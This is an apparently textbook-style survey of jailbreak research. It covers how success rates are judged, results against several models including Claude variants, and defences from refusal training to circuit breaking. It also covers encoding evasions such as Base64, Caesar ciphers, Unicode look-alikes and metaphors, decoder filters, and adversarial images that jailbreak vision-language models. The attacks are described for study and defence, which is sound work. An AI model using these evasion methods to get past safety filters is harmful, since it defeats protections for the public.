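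Jailbreak experiments also lack a check that is available for attacks on classifiers. An attack on a classifier should always succeed when ε, the limit on the size of the change, is removed, so if it sometimes fails, the attack is faulty. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, point out that attacks on language models already have no such limit, yet automated ones often fail, even against models without added defences. When a jailbreak fails, the model may be robust or the attack may be poor, and the researcher cannot raise ε to find out which.

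Rando and colleagues also question the view that jailbreaks may be the simpler problem because the defender has only one behaviour to prevent, whatever the context. They argue that this behaviour can take endless forms, since an attacker can break a harmful request into questions that are harmless one by one. A customer could split up even the request for the shop's fixed code, asking for one letter in each of five conversations, and no single reply would contain MAPLE.

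A narrow goal still helps, because it gives the developer something definite to train against and test. Schwinn and colleagues recommend narrowing goals in this way and measuring each kind of harm separately. For example, some jailbreak tests count copying copyrighted text as a failure, although some developers never trained their models to refuse it. A high failure rate on those requests reflects a design choice, and averaging it with results for weapons requests makes the average hard to interpret.

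### Why counting every non-refusal overstates success

The easiest way to judge a reply is phrase matching, which counts a jailbreak as successful whenever the reply contains no stock refusal phrase, even if it is incoherent, off-topic or empty. Wei and colleagues read the replies, so they did not count incoherent or off-topic ones as successes, but they too ignored whether an on-topic answer was accurate or good.

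Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a reported success rate of 43% on GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. The published example looked alarming because it showed only the start of a reply. The full replies they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They then hired five people to rate 1,361 replies from 17 jailbreak methods and four models, and compared the median ratings with those of automated judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching scored the replies 0.48 too high on average. Its ranking of the methods had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so the methods it rated as more effective tended to be those that people rated as less effective.

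Souly and colleagues trace this to a side effect of the attacks. In two experiments, rewriting prompts in the manner of a jailbreak made models less able to answer them well. Someone who wants help with breaking into a website gains little from a method that also spoils the model's programming. They therefore designed a judge that scores willingness and quality together:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

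A language model decides whether the reply is a refusal (1 if it is, 0 if not) and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. The formula gives a refusal 0. For any other reply, it rescales the two ratings to between 0 and 1 and averages them, so an answer rated 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness gets (0.75 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.5. An answer with the lowest rating for both also gets 0. This judge's average error against the human ratings was about 0.01.

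Phrase matching can also fail for trivial reasons. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, sent 250 prompts to each of seven small open-weight models. By phrase matching, attacks succeeded on 40.8% of prompts with Llama 3.1 8B and on 16.8% with its predecessor, Llama 3 8B. Most of this apparent drop in safety came from a mismatch in apostrophes. The list of refusal phrases contained only straight ones, and Llama 3.1 often wrote "can't" with a curly one, so phrase matching counted those refusals as successful attacks. There were at least 49 of them, and removing them lowers the model's rate to about 21%. When another language model judged the content of the replies, the rates were 18.4% for Llama 3.1 and 17.2% for Llama 3.

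Judges can also err in the other direction. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares automated judges with human majority votes on 596 replies. It reports precision, the share of replies a judge flags that people also call harmful, and recall, the share of harmful replies that the judge flags. The two determine how far a published success rate is off:

reported rate = true rate × recall / precision.

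A classifier trained for the task had a recall of 0.974 and a precision of 0.835, so it would report a true rate of 50% as about 58%. Three general chat models had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. The one with the lowest recall would report a true rate of 50% as 3% or 4%. Adding one sentence of refusal before an otherwise unchanged harmful reply made these chat models reverse their verdict in 39–88% of cases, so they may judge a model safe when it says it cannot help and then helps anyway.

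A judge's errors depend on the model and the attack, so they can distort comparisons between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that, according to a rule-based judge, succeeded on 24% of requests with Claude Haiku and 40% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, which reverses the order. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that wraps the request in layers of science fiction. It scored zero in 150 cases when judged by one trained classifier and 37.3% when judged by the criteria of Souly and colleagues. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) finds that the most reliable judges ask several narrow questions about the reply instead of giving a single overall verdict. Even these judges have much more trouble with borderline answers than with plain refusals.

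### Thirteen attacks on ten models

In *SoK* (a "systematisation of knowledge" published in May 2026), Xu, Hu and colleagues ran 13 kinds of jailbreak against ten models released from 2023 to 2025. Every model faced the same attacks and requests, so the comparison is fairer than one between separate papers. The average success rate was 59.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 23.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 23.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 16.8% for o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers.

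Later and larger models were not always safer. Qwen3-235B, from 2025, had an average attack success rate of 61.8%, slightly worse than the 56.6% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B from the year before. This supports Wei and colleagues' argument that scale alone would not solve the problem. Niloy and Rahaman found no significant relation between size and success rate, but they tested only seven models, too few to detect any but a very strong relation.

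Each model's vulnerability also varies widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. One attack searches for effective wording using the model's own word probabilities. It succeeded on at least 91% of requests with six of the models and on none with o1-mini. Another attack gives the model an apparently harmless task, such as completing computer code, that it can only do well by producing the forbidden content. This succeeded on 68.5% of requests with o1-mini and 79.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An attacker needs only one method that works, so the highest success rate against a model is a better measure of its vulnerability than the average. Spreading an attack over several turns of conversation also worked on most models. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because safety training mostly uses short exchanges, which would make it another case of mismatched generalisation.

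In the study by Niloy and Rahaman, disguising the request with codes or altered spelling looked like the strongest of five approaches. The judge counted 62.3% of the replies as harmful, but it rated only 7.1% of all replies as fully harmful. It rated the others as partly harmful because they had gaps or heavy caveats. Nobody had yet validated this judge against human labels, and a first check by a non-expert found far less harm. The tested models have between 3 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so the result is weak evidence about the largest commercial models.

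### The 2026 test of three Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, reports a much larger test of newer models. Franco used an open-weight language model with its refusals removed to attack Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The test used 7,826 "intents", short statements of something harmful that a user might want.

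The strongest method was an adaptive tree search. The attacking model writes several versions of a request and sends them to the target. A scorer rates the replies, the program drops the least promising versions, and the attacker rewrites the others based on the target's replies. This repeats for up to three rounds. A simpler method rewrites the request once, using a persuasion technique such as an appeal to authority, without any feedback from the target. The fixed templates put every request into the same form, such as a code, a role-play script or an encyclopaedia article.

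Franco judged the results in two stages. A scorer flagged possible successes during the attack, and five models from five companies then reviewed them. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of the five models classified the reply as harmful.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
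| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | no test |
| Attempts that received any reply (tree search and persuasion) | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, counting only attempts with a reply | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, counting only attempts with a reply | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

The template figures come from 46,956 attempts against each of the first two models, so chance does not explain why they are low. They suggest that well-known disguises have lost most of their effectiveness against these models, although a fixed template is the easiest kind of disguise to train against. An attacker who adapts to the target succeeds far more often, and often quickly. About half of the tree search's successes against the two Fable models came in the first round.

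Much of Fable 5's good result came from empty replies, which cannot be harmful and which it gave to 44% of the attempts. When Franco counted only the attempts that drew a reply, the tree search worked almost as well against Fable 5 as against Opus 4.8. The lower figure, which includes the empty replies, is the right measure of how dangerous the model was as it stood, since empty replies do protect the public. The adjusted figure is more relevant to what would happen if Anthropic made the model reply more often.

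Fable 5.1 seems to resist attacks less well than Fable 5, particularly persuasion, but part of the increase in success rates may be due to a better attacker. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other models, using a newer attacking model (Qwen3.8-27B instead of Qwen3-32B) and a different scorer to steer the tree search. Franco replies that a better attacker should have raised all the results by similar amounts, whereas the success rate of persuasion rose about eighteenfold and that of the tree search less than twofold. But a better attacker could help persuasion more, because a single persuasive message depends entirely on how well the attacker writes, while a tree search gives a poor writer several chances to improve. The results on child-safety intents are stronger evidence, because the success rate of the tree search fell from 10.2% with Fable 5 to 5.5% with Fable 5.1, and a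 better attacker can't explain a fall. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco has not done so.

The results also depend on the threshold of four votes. The strictest judge confirmed 20.0% of the flagged replies and the most lenient 66.5%. Fable 5 had the lowest success rate at every threshold from one vote to five. Opus 4.8 did worse than Fable 5.1 at thresholds of one or two votes, and better at three or more. The panel never saw harmful replies that the first scorer had missed, which probably lowered all the rates. Franco read a small sample of unanimous verdicts and found that about a fifth of the replies opened like a refusal or a lesson. Most of these went on to supply what the attacker wanted, so the panel was right to count them. No one has checked a larger sample by hand.

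### Refusal training and training on known attacks

In its basic form, refusal training shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals as the preferred answers. If every training example that mentions poison has a refusal as its answer, the model may learn to refuse to say which houseplants are poisonous to cats. Developers can therefore include harmless requests that look like harmful ones, along with helpful answers to them.

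Adversarial training adds jailbreaks to the harmful examples used in training. In the version Mądry and colleagues designed for pictures, a program searches for the worst input within a distance ε of the original picture. For language models, the search would have to cover every possible text, so developers train on attacks people or programs have already found. Rando and colleagues conclude that nobody can state precisely how much security such training provides. Some researchers instead restore a size limit by making small changes to the numbers inside the network during training, but this limit doesn't correspond to any limit on what an attacker may type.

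Claude v1.3 was an early example of how training on known attacks can protect a model from those attacks but leave it open to others. Wei and colleagues found evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. Every role-play attack failed on it, including one that succeeded on 75% of requests with GPT-4, but other methods still worked. Franco's results may show the same pattern three years later. Fable 5.1 resisted attacks on child safety better than Fable 5 did, which Franco takes as a sign that targeted repairs work. However, the tree search and persuasion together succeeded in 45.6% of attempts against Fable 5.1 on psychological manipulation. Outsiders cannot tell which attacks Anthropic trained on, so the link to training is a reasonable guess.

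Developers can easily supplement refusal training with a reminder in the system prompt that the model must refuse harmful requests however the user presents them. Niloy and Rahaman found that this reduced the attack success rate from 50% to 10% on a Mistral model and from 45% to 5% on Llama 3.1. They used only 20 prompts per model and the phrase-matching judge with the apostrophe problem, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Xu and colleagues tested a similar reminder more widely. On Llama 3, it prevented at least 62% of each attack's successes, but on another Mistral model it had almost no effect on four of the 13 attacks. They suggest that the reminder's effect depends on how well the developer has already trained the model to refuse.

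### Reasoning about the policy before answering

Some developers train a model to work through its safety policy in writing before it answers. This could help with both failures of safety training. When the model first restates a disguised request in plain words, it puts the request in a form that its refusal training covers. And if it has already considered whether to help, an instruction about how to begin its answer should influence the decision less.

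OpenAI used this method for o1-mini, which had the lowest average attack success rate of the ten models that Xu and colleagues tested. They suggest that the reasoning, extensive red teaming and several layers of protection are likely causes. Their experiment cannot separate these causes, because o1-mini differs from the other models in many ways. Doing so would require comparing two copies of one model, only one of which had been trained to reason about the policy. The 68.5% success rate of the attack that hides its aim inside another task shows a limit of the method. A rule against an output does not help if the model fails to detect that the task will produce it.

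### Training the model's internal representations

As a language model processes text, each layer of the network produces long lists of numbers, which researchers call representations. A method called circuit breaking changes these representations instead of training the model to give particular refusals. One part of the training makes the representations of harmful text as different as possible from what they were before, so that the model can no longer continue that text sensibly. Another part keeps the representations of harmless text as they were. The method aims to prevent a harmful behaviour in every context. Because many different prompts may lead to similar representations of the same harmful content, the defender might not have to foresee the wording of each prompt.

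Xu and colleagues measured how much circuit breaking helped two small models, using the relative reduction in success:

(rate without the defence − rate with it) / rate without it.

Without the defence, the attack that exploits word probabilities succeeded on 97% of requests with Llama 3. The defence prevented 89.7% of these successes, lowering the rate to about 10%. On the Mistral model, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt succeeded on 79.5% of requests without the defence. The defence prevented 46.5% of those successes, lowering the rate to about 43%. It reduced the success of attacks spread over several turns by 62.9% on Mistral but only 24.3% on Llama 3.

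These figures probably overstate how well the defence works, because the attacks were general ones, not designed to beat it. Xu and colleagues call for tests with attacks aimed at the model's representations. In earlier work on images, researchers made a classifier's internal values look ordinary and so fooled detectors that inspected them. Rando and colleagues report that similar defences for language models have already failed to block harmful behaviour reliably.

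### The cost in wrongly refused requests

A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score in every experiment described so far. Tests of a defence therefore also need to measure the share of harmless requests that it makes the model refuse, and much of the recent evidence lacks this measurement. Franco sent only harmful intents, so the results don't show how many legitimate questions Fable 5 would also have left unanswered. Niloy and Rahaman did not measure wrongful refusals for the reminder, their most successful defence. They tested three other defences, which check or rewrite the prompt before the model sees it, on ten harmless prompts, and these defences blocked none of them. Ten prompts prove very little, since a defence that wrongly blocks a quarter of all harmless requests would still pass such a test about one time in eighteen.

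Xu and colleagues checked whether defences made a model worse at logic, mathematics and answering questions. Circuit breaking caused a small loss of accuracy and added almost no delay. Such tests are unlikely to reveal wrongful refusals, which are more likely when a harmless request resembles a harmful one, as when a nurse asks about overdoses or a novelist about a murder. For example, Wei and colleagues found in 2023 that Claude v1.3 refused even a harmless control request when it was combined with role-play prompts that the model had apparently learned to reject.

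Even a low rate of wrongful refusal matters, because attacks are rare. Suppose the shop's assistant has 10,000 conversations a day, and 20 of them are attempts to get the discount code. A defence that lowers the attackers' success rate from 10% to 5% prevents one leak a day. If it also makes the assistant refuse 0.5% of ordinary requests, about 50 honest customers a day go without an answer. That trade-off isn't worthwhile to protect a discount code, but it could be for a model that might otherwise help someone make a weapon.

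## Experiments on encoded content and on filters that decode it

### Two failures with different repairs

An encoded request can get past a chatbot's protections in two ways. The filter may fail to decode text that the model behind it can decode. Or the model may interpret the request correctly and answer it anyway because its safety training covered only plain wording, a problem Wei and colleagues described as mismatched generalisation. A test that counts only successful attacks doesn't distinguish between these failures, which need different fixes. In the first case, the text must be decoded before it is filtered. In the second, the model needs training on encoded requests, or training to restate a request in plain words before deciding whether to help.

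Better safety training could help against the customer who asks the crockery shop's assistant for M-A-P-L-E, but not against the employee who posts it in a product review, because only the filter checks reviews.

Encodings can work on characters, on words, on the choice of language or on meaning. The table shows the shop's discount code in each form.

| What changes | MAPLE in disguise | What recovers it |
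|---|---|---|
| Characters: another style of the same letters | ＭＡＰＬＥ (full-width letters) | Unicode normalisation |
| Characters: look-alikes from another alphabet | MАPLE (with a Cyrillic А) | A table of confusable characters |
| Characters: additions | M-A-P-L-E | Deleting the additions |
| Characters: a standard code or cipher | TUFQTEU= (Base64) or NBQMF (each letter moved one place) | A decoder |
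| Words | acer (a gardener's name for the tree) | A filter that judges meaning |
| Language | érable (French) | Translation |
| Metaphor | "It goes well on pancakes" | The request that it answers |

### Undoing changes to characters

Computers store each character as a number under a standard called Unicode. An ordinary A is number 65, the full-width Ａ found in Chinese and Japanese text is 65,313, and the Cyrillic А is 1,040. A person sees all three as the same letter, but a word search compares the numbers and finds no match.

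Normalisation replaces characters that Unicode treats as equivalent with one standard form. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) sets out the rules. NFKC, the version most useful to a filter, also merges characters that differ only in style or layout. UnicodeFYI's *NFKC (Compatibility Composition)* gives examples: a full-width A becomes a plain A, a circled 1 becomes 1, and a raised 2 becomes an ordinary 2. ＭＡＰＬＥ therefore becomes MAPLE, and the shop's search finds it. The step takes almost no time, but it loses information, since 10² becomes 102. The filter should therefore normalise a copy and keep the customer's text unchanged.

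NFKC does not change the Cyrillic А, because it is a different letter, not a styled form of the Latin one. To catch look-alikes, the filter needs a table of confusable characters, such as the one that accompanies the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025). RubyDoc.info's *Unicode::Confusable* describes the procedure, in which a program normalises the text, removes characters that have no visible effect, replaces each confusable character with its standard look-alike and normalises again. If two strings are identical after these steps, they look alike.

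*confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, by paultendo, reports that the official table covers about 6,565 characters and is meant to detect look-alikes, not to clean up text. A website can use it to check whether a new username imitates an old one. The shop's word search can also use it, provided that the shop converts MAPLE on its own list in the same way. A filter built from a language model has no list to convert, and the converted text may be full of odd spellings.

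*Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) measured this side effect on nine detectors that estimate whether a person or a machine wrote a text. The researchers set each detector to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary human writing, then disguised both human and machine texts. Invisible characters made two trained classifiers miss all the machine texts, but made a detector based on word probabilities flag 98% of the human texts. Cleaning the texts restored all nine detectors to their performance before the attack.

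For look-alike letters, the researchers compared a short table of 47 pairs with Unicode's full list. The full list removed 98% of the substituted characters and the short table only 62%, yet detection recovered about equally well with either. The full list also altered 15% of the undisguised documents, compared with 3% for the short table, and caused four of the nine detectors to wrongly flag more human writing. The short table caused no extra false flags, but the researchers had designed it for this particular attack, and an attacker who knew the table could use a letter it lacks.

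Deleting hyphens and spaces would reveal the word in "M-A-P-L-E", but it can also create words that nobody wrote. A search that ignores capitals would then find "maple" in "The map lets you find our shop". The Polish safety filter in *Baszta* (2026) does a narrower clean-up that rejoins spaced-out letters and converts digits used as letters, but leaves web addresses, email addresses and numbers alone. Its designers chose not to restore missing accents, partly because the intended word is often uncertain. For example, a writer who leaves out accents could use "sad" to mean either "sad" (orchard) or "sąd" (court).

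The timing of these steps also matters. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which describes another detector of machine-written text, recommends training on raw text and normalising only when the detector checks a document. An earlier version also normalised the training texts, which removed the disguised examples the detector could have learned from.

### Decoding ciphers and translating

Normalisation does not change TUFQTEU= or NBQMF, because every character in them is already plain. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) reports the same limit in a scanner that protects AI agents handling payments. The scanner caught instructions written in look-alike letters, in full-width letters or with invisible characters, but it missed instructions in Base64 and in the percent codes of web addresses, which would have needed a decoder.

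*DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) puts such a decoder in front of Llama Guard 3, an open-weight language model that serves as a safety filter. The decoder first tries to decode the input as Base64. If that fails, it identifies the language and translates the text if it is Zulu, which Llama Guard handles badly. Otherwise it tries every shift of a Caesar cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, until a language detector classes the result as English. If an encoded sentence contained NBQMF, the decoder would move each letter back one place, and the filter would receive MAPLE.

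Yang and colleagues also retrained the filter on a tenth of their attack prompts. With both changes, the share of harmful requests it blocked rose from 2.55% to 98.74% for Base64, from 4.84% to 84.91% for the Caesar cipher and from 32.73% to 76.33% for Zulu.

It is less clear how much of this came from decoding. The test covered ten kinds of attack, of which these encodings were three:

| Version of the filter | Share of all attacks blocked |
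|---|---|
| Original Llama Guard | 57.65% |
| With the decoder only | 76.23% |
| With retraining only | 92.31% |
| With both | 94.05% |

If the decoder affected only the three encodings, it added about 62 percentage points to the original filter's performance on them. But on the same assumption, the retrained filter blocked about 80% of the encoded requests without any decoder. It probably learned to flag text that looks encoded, since every example in its training was an attack labelled "unsafe" and an hour of training is unlikely to have taught it to read a Caesar cipher. Such a filter might block a customer's request because it contains a harmless Base64 string. Yang and colleagues did not test this. False alarms rose from 0.13% to 1.12% of 2,000 harmless requests, but all of those were in plain English.

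They did not measure the delay either. Decoding Base64 and trying the 25 shifts takes very little computing, but translation requires another model. The prototype used Google's online service, which a company with confidential messages would have to replace with its own model. A translating filter will also encounter more innocent uses of the listed word, such as a French customer's question about a salad bowl "en érable" ("made of maple").

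A filter has to try more decodings when an attacker puts one encoding inside another. A filter with ten decoders that tried every sequence of up to three would have 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 sequences to try, although it could abandon many of them as soon as a decoder rejected its input. Each extra attempt also raises the chance that harmless text will match a listed word. For example, moving every letter of "cheer" forward seven places in the alphabet gives another English word, "jolly".

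### Detecting a disguise without decoding it

A filter can use less computation by blocking anything that looks encoded. Language models split text into tokens, and common words are often single tokens. Encoded text breaks into many short pieces, so it has fewer characters per token. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes a filter based on this ratio, which takes no extra computation because the system has to split the text anyway. With the tokenisers of four models, the filter distinguished encoded from ordinary prompts with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of at least 0.99.

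That is an excellent result for detecting encoded text, but it does not show whether the text is harmful. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) illustrates the difference by pairing a risky request with a harmless one for each kind of disguise. The harmless ones include a request to decode a greeting in Base64, a question about why web addresses write a space as %20, and a query about an order number that mixes letters and digits, which the shop would receive every day.

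Some filters instead block text to which a language model assigns a low probability. In Yang and colleagues' test, one such filter blocked 28.67% of the attacks and 26.75% of the harmless plain-English requests, so it hardly distinguished between them. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) reports that with a filter of this kind in place, GPT-4o deciphered only 10% of harmless Caesar-cipher texts exactly, a score at least four-fifths lower than without the filter.

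Foreign languages and code can cause false alarms even in filters that look for particular content. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* tested its scanner on 50 harmless texts, including shop policies and technical documentation. Hebrew policy text, blocks of code and tutorials with numbered steps each caused two false alarms. Fifty invented samples can't give a reliable false-alarm rate, but they show where developers should look for errors.

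*DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that doesn't need to know the encoding. A language model breaks the request into a structured list of its parts and how they relate, then rebuilds the request from that list alone. The system compares the rebuilt request with the original to find anything missing. A request scattered through computer code may lose content in this process, while a plain question about a refund should not. A separate check judges the original wording. The system reduced the success rate of attacks disguised as code from 15.2% to 0.1%, and wrongly blocked 2.2% and 1.6% of the requests in two harmless sets.

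The check runs while the main model writes its answer, and the system holds the answer back until the check finishes. If the check takes three seconds and the answer takes five, the customer waits about five seconds, not eight. But the customer can't watch the answer appear word by word during the check, and the operator pays for several extra runs of a large model on every request.

### Filters that recognise the content and still pass it

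A decoder is the right fix only if the filter could not read the encoded text. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Unread or Unenforced?* using two open-weight filters, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to distinguish 100 harmful requests from 100 harmless ones on matching topics, based on each filter's internal values. They trained it only on plain text, then applied it unchanged to the same requests in 19 encodings. If the probe can still identify a harmful request that the filter passes as safe, the filter's internal values contain the information it needs, and the fault probably lies in how it makes the decision. More training on such decisions could then help. If the internal values lack that information, the filter has no basis for a better decision.

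Llama Guard blocked 85 of the 100 harmful requests in full-width letters and WildGuard blocked none, although normalisation would have made the full-width text identical to the original. Neither filter blocked more than 2 in 100 requests in any true cipher. When the researchers inserted invisible characters, both filters blocked most of the requests, but about 8 in 100 passed Llama Guard, and about 7 in 100 passed WildGuard, even though the probe found harmful content in them.

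Such failures had at first looked much more common. A probe suggested that Llama Guard recognised 77 of 100 harmful requests in one Caesar cipher, though the filter blocked none of them. But the general language model underlying Llama Guard could not decode that cipher, so the probe must have responded to something other than the meaning. After Zhang, Feng and colleagues controlled for the length of the requests and for the probe's memory of particular ones, they could trust it on only three encodings for Llama Guard and four for WildGuard. None of these was a true cipher, so the experiments leave open why the filters miss ciphers. The models underlying Llama Guard and WildGuard could not decode 12 and 14 of the 19 encodings, respectively, so inability to read the text is the more likely reason in most cases, and adding a decoder is the better use of effort.

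The researchers also tested each filter on harmless requests. WildGuard blocked 25 of the 100 harmful requests when extra accent marks disguised the letters, but this is not good evidence of partial protection, because it also blocked 45 of the 100 harmless requests in plain text.

*SinoGlyphBench* (2026) tests moderation in Chinese, where writers can disguise a character by changing its visual form. It divides the task further, requiring a model to read the form on the page, work out the intended message and then judge it. The tested models failed at all three stages. A table of confusable characters would help a model read the text but not judge it.

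### Synonyms and metaphors

Synonym substitution can't be reversed with a table or decoder, so a filter has no such way to turn "acer" back into MAPLE. Shill and Nandi replaced about a fifth of the words in each document with synonyms, and their clean-up restored none of the documents. The share of machine texts that one leading detector caught fell from 74% to 30%. This drop overstates the danger for a filter that looks for harmful content. A detector of machine writing depends on word choice, which synonyms alter, whereas a request for help with a burglary means much the same in different words. Synonyms defeat a word search, but a filter that judges meaning has a fair chance of catching the reworded request.

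A filter that sees only the reply may not have enough information to decode a metaphor. If the customer asks for a hint about the tree that the discount code refers to, and the assistant replies "It goes well on pancakes", the reply on its own looks like small talk. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe real attacks of this kind on Anthropic's filters, in which the attackers told the model to refer to chemicals as food flavourings. They distinguish such replies from replies in Base64, which a filter can decode without seeing the request. The remedy is an exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with the request.

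### Why fixed templates now almost always fail

Recent results for the models themselves look very good. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco's fixed templates succeeded in fewer than 0.2% of attempts against two Claude models. But only some of those templates were encodings. The set included Base64 and character ciphers, along with templates that split the request into pieces, gave examples first, used role-play or imitated an encyclopaedia article.

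Although the results are pooled across six methods, they limit how successful any one method could have been. Each model faced 46,956 attempts, one per method for each of 7,826 harmful aims. If all 80 successes against Opus 4.8 had come from Base64, that method's success rate would have been 1.0%. For Fable 5, with 17 successes, the limit is 0.2% for any one method. By comparison, Base64 worked on 34% of requests with GPT-4 in 2023.

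The result does not show which part of the system was responsible. Franco could see only the system's responses, and the model may have decoded the request and refused it, the model may have misread it, or a filter may have intervened. The templates also did not change after a refusal, and Franco did not test an attacker who invents a new cipher when the old one fails.

### What encoding costs the attacker

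Encoding also makes the model do extra work, which may make its answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly when they asked the questions plainly. Its accuracy fell to 32.3% under one attack scheme and 49% under another, both of which scatter the question through a longer text and disguise the answer. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%.

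Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, give such losses a name and a formula:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy.

For Claude Opus 4 the tax was therefore about 56% with one scheme and 34% with the other. Nikolić and colleagues wanted to measure the loss without having to judge whether dangerous instructions would work. They made models refuse harmless questions in mathematics or biology, used jailbreaks to get round the refusals, and marked the answers against the known solutions. They counted only questions that the model had answered, so that they would not mistake a refusal for a loss of ability. Simply telling the model to ignore the ban on these questions caused no loss, which shows that the ban had not damaged the model.

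Their highest figure, a 92% loss of accuracy in mathematics, came from an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, so it is not evidence about encoding. Translation was the only encoding among their eight attacks, and it reduced a Llama model's accuracy on the hardest mathematics problems by more than 40%.

They also found that larger Llama models lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones. A later study of Claude models, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found instead that more capable models lost less. Zhu and colleagues applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them ciphers, to harmless science questions, mostly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while the much more capable Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at length. The choice of attacks may explain much of the disagreement. Much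 of the accuracy lost to a cipher comes from failing to decode the question, and Zhu and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 could read ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Greater ability helps less if a rewriting attack has already garbled the question.

Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking for each answer, such as telling the model to decode the text first, and kept the best score. This probably overstates the attacker's results a little, although a determined attacker would experiment too. The tax was higher on questions that need reasoning. Averaged over all the models, it was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on a biology test that mostly requires recall. In a preliminary trial on a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost 40%.

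A cipher that gets past a filter may also reduce the model's accuracy more than most ciphers do. One of the most complicated ciphers in the study got past Anthropic's filter in 52–92% of tests, depending on the model, but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. Most of the others rarely got past the filter. This trade-off currently favours the defender, but it is likely to weaken. Companies prefer small, cheap filters because they have to run them on every message, so each improvement in the main model can increase the number of codes that the model can read but the filter cannot.

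The loss of accuracy caused by encoding hinders attackers most when they need a long and correct answer, such as a procedure with many steps. It doesn't protect the shop, because a model that makes mistakes in a scientific argument written in cipher can still spell out five letters.

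## Attacks that fit two categories, and how standards classify them

The three attacks on the crockery shop are easy to tell apart because each combines one method with one goal. But "adversarial perturbation" mainly describes how the attacker alters an input, while "jailbreak" describes what the attacker wants. "Evasion by encoding" describes both a method (rewriting the content) and a goal (getting it past a filter). An attacker can therefore use a perturbation to achieve a jailbreak. Three groups of researchers published experiments of this kind in June and July 2023.

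### Jailbreaks that use altered pictures

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) first tested text attacks in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* They used a program to search for up to 30 tokens that would make Vicuna, an open chatbot with some safety training, produce a chosen toxic phrase. The better of two published search methods succeeded at most 8% of the time. Such a low rate could mean that the model is robust or that the attack is weak.

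To find out which, they first used brute force to look for inputs that made GPT-2, a small older model, produce a particular unlikely word. They then tested whether the search methods could find such an input. A solution always existed, but the better method found one in only 11.1% of cases, and in 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens. The search was weak, so its failure on Vicuna was poor evidence that Vicuna was safe.

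Attacks using pictures were much easier than attacks using text. A vision-language model turns a picture into the same kind of numbers that it uses for words, so an attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the probability of each word in the reply. Carlini and colleagues started from random noise and ran projected gradient descent for up to 500 steps to make the reply begin with the chosen phrase. This worked every time on all four small open models they tested. Their test was lenient because they counted any reply containing the phrase as a success. By the same rule, they had counted a reply in the text experiments in which Vicuna swore at the user and then explained that it was joking.

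Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) made a single picture that could get a model to comply with many different requests (*Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*). They adjusted the picture, with no request attached, to raise the probability of 66 derogatory sentences. They then showed it to the model MiniGPT-4 with each of 40 harmful requests, sampled ten replies per request and read them all. The table gives the share of replies that complied.

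| Picture shown with the request | Attacks on social groups | Disinformation | Violence or crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Each value changed by at most 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| No limit on the change | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |

The 66 sentences contained no instructions for crimes, yet the picture made the model more likely to give them. But MiniGPT-4 already complied with half of those requests when it was given an ordinary picture, so its safeguards were weak before the attack. The results for LLaVA are better evidence, because its underlying language model, Llama 2, had received much more safety training. On 1,225 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, an automated judge found toxic content in 9.2% of LLaVA's replies without the attack and 52.3% with it. Pictures designed on the other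 two models raised the rate only to 17.9% and 20.6%, so the attack transferred to LLaVA but was much less effective.

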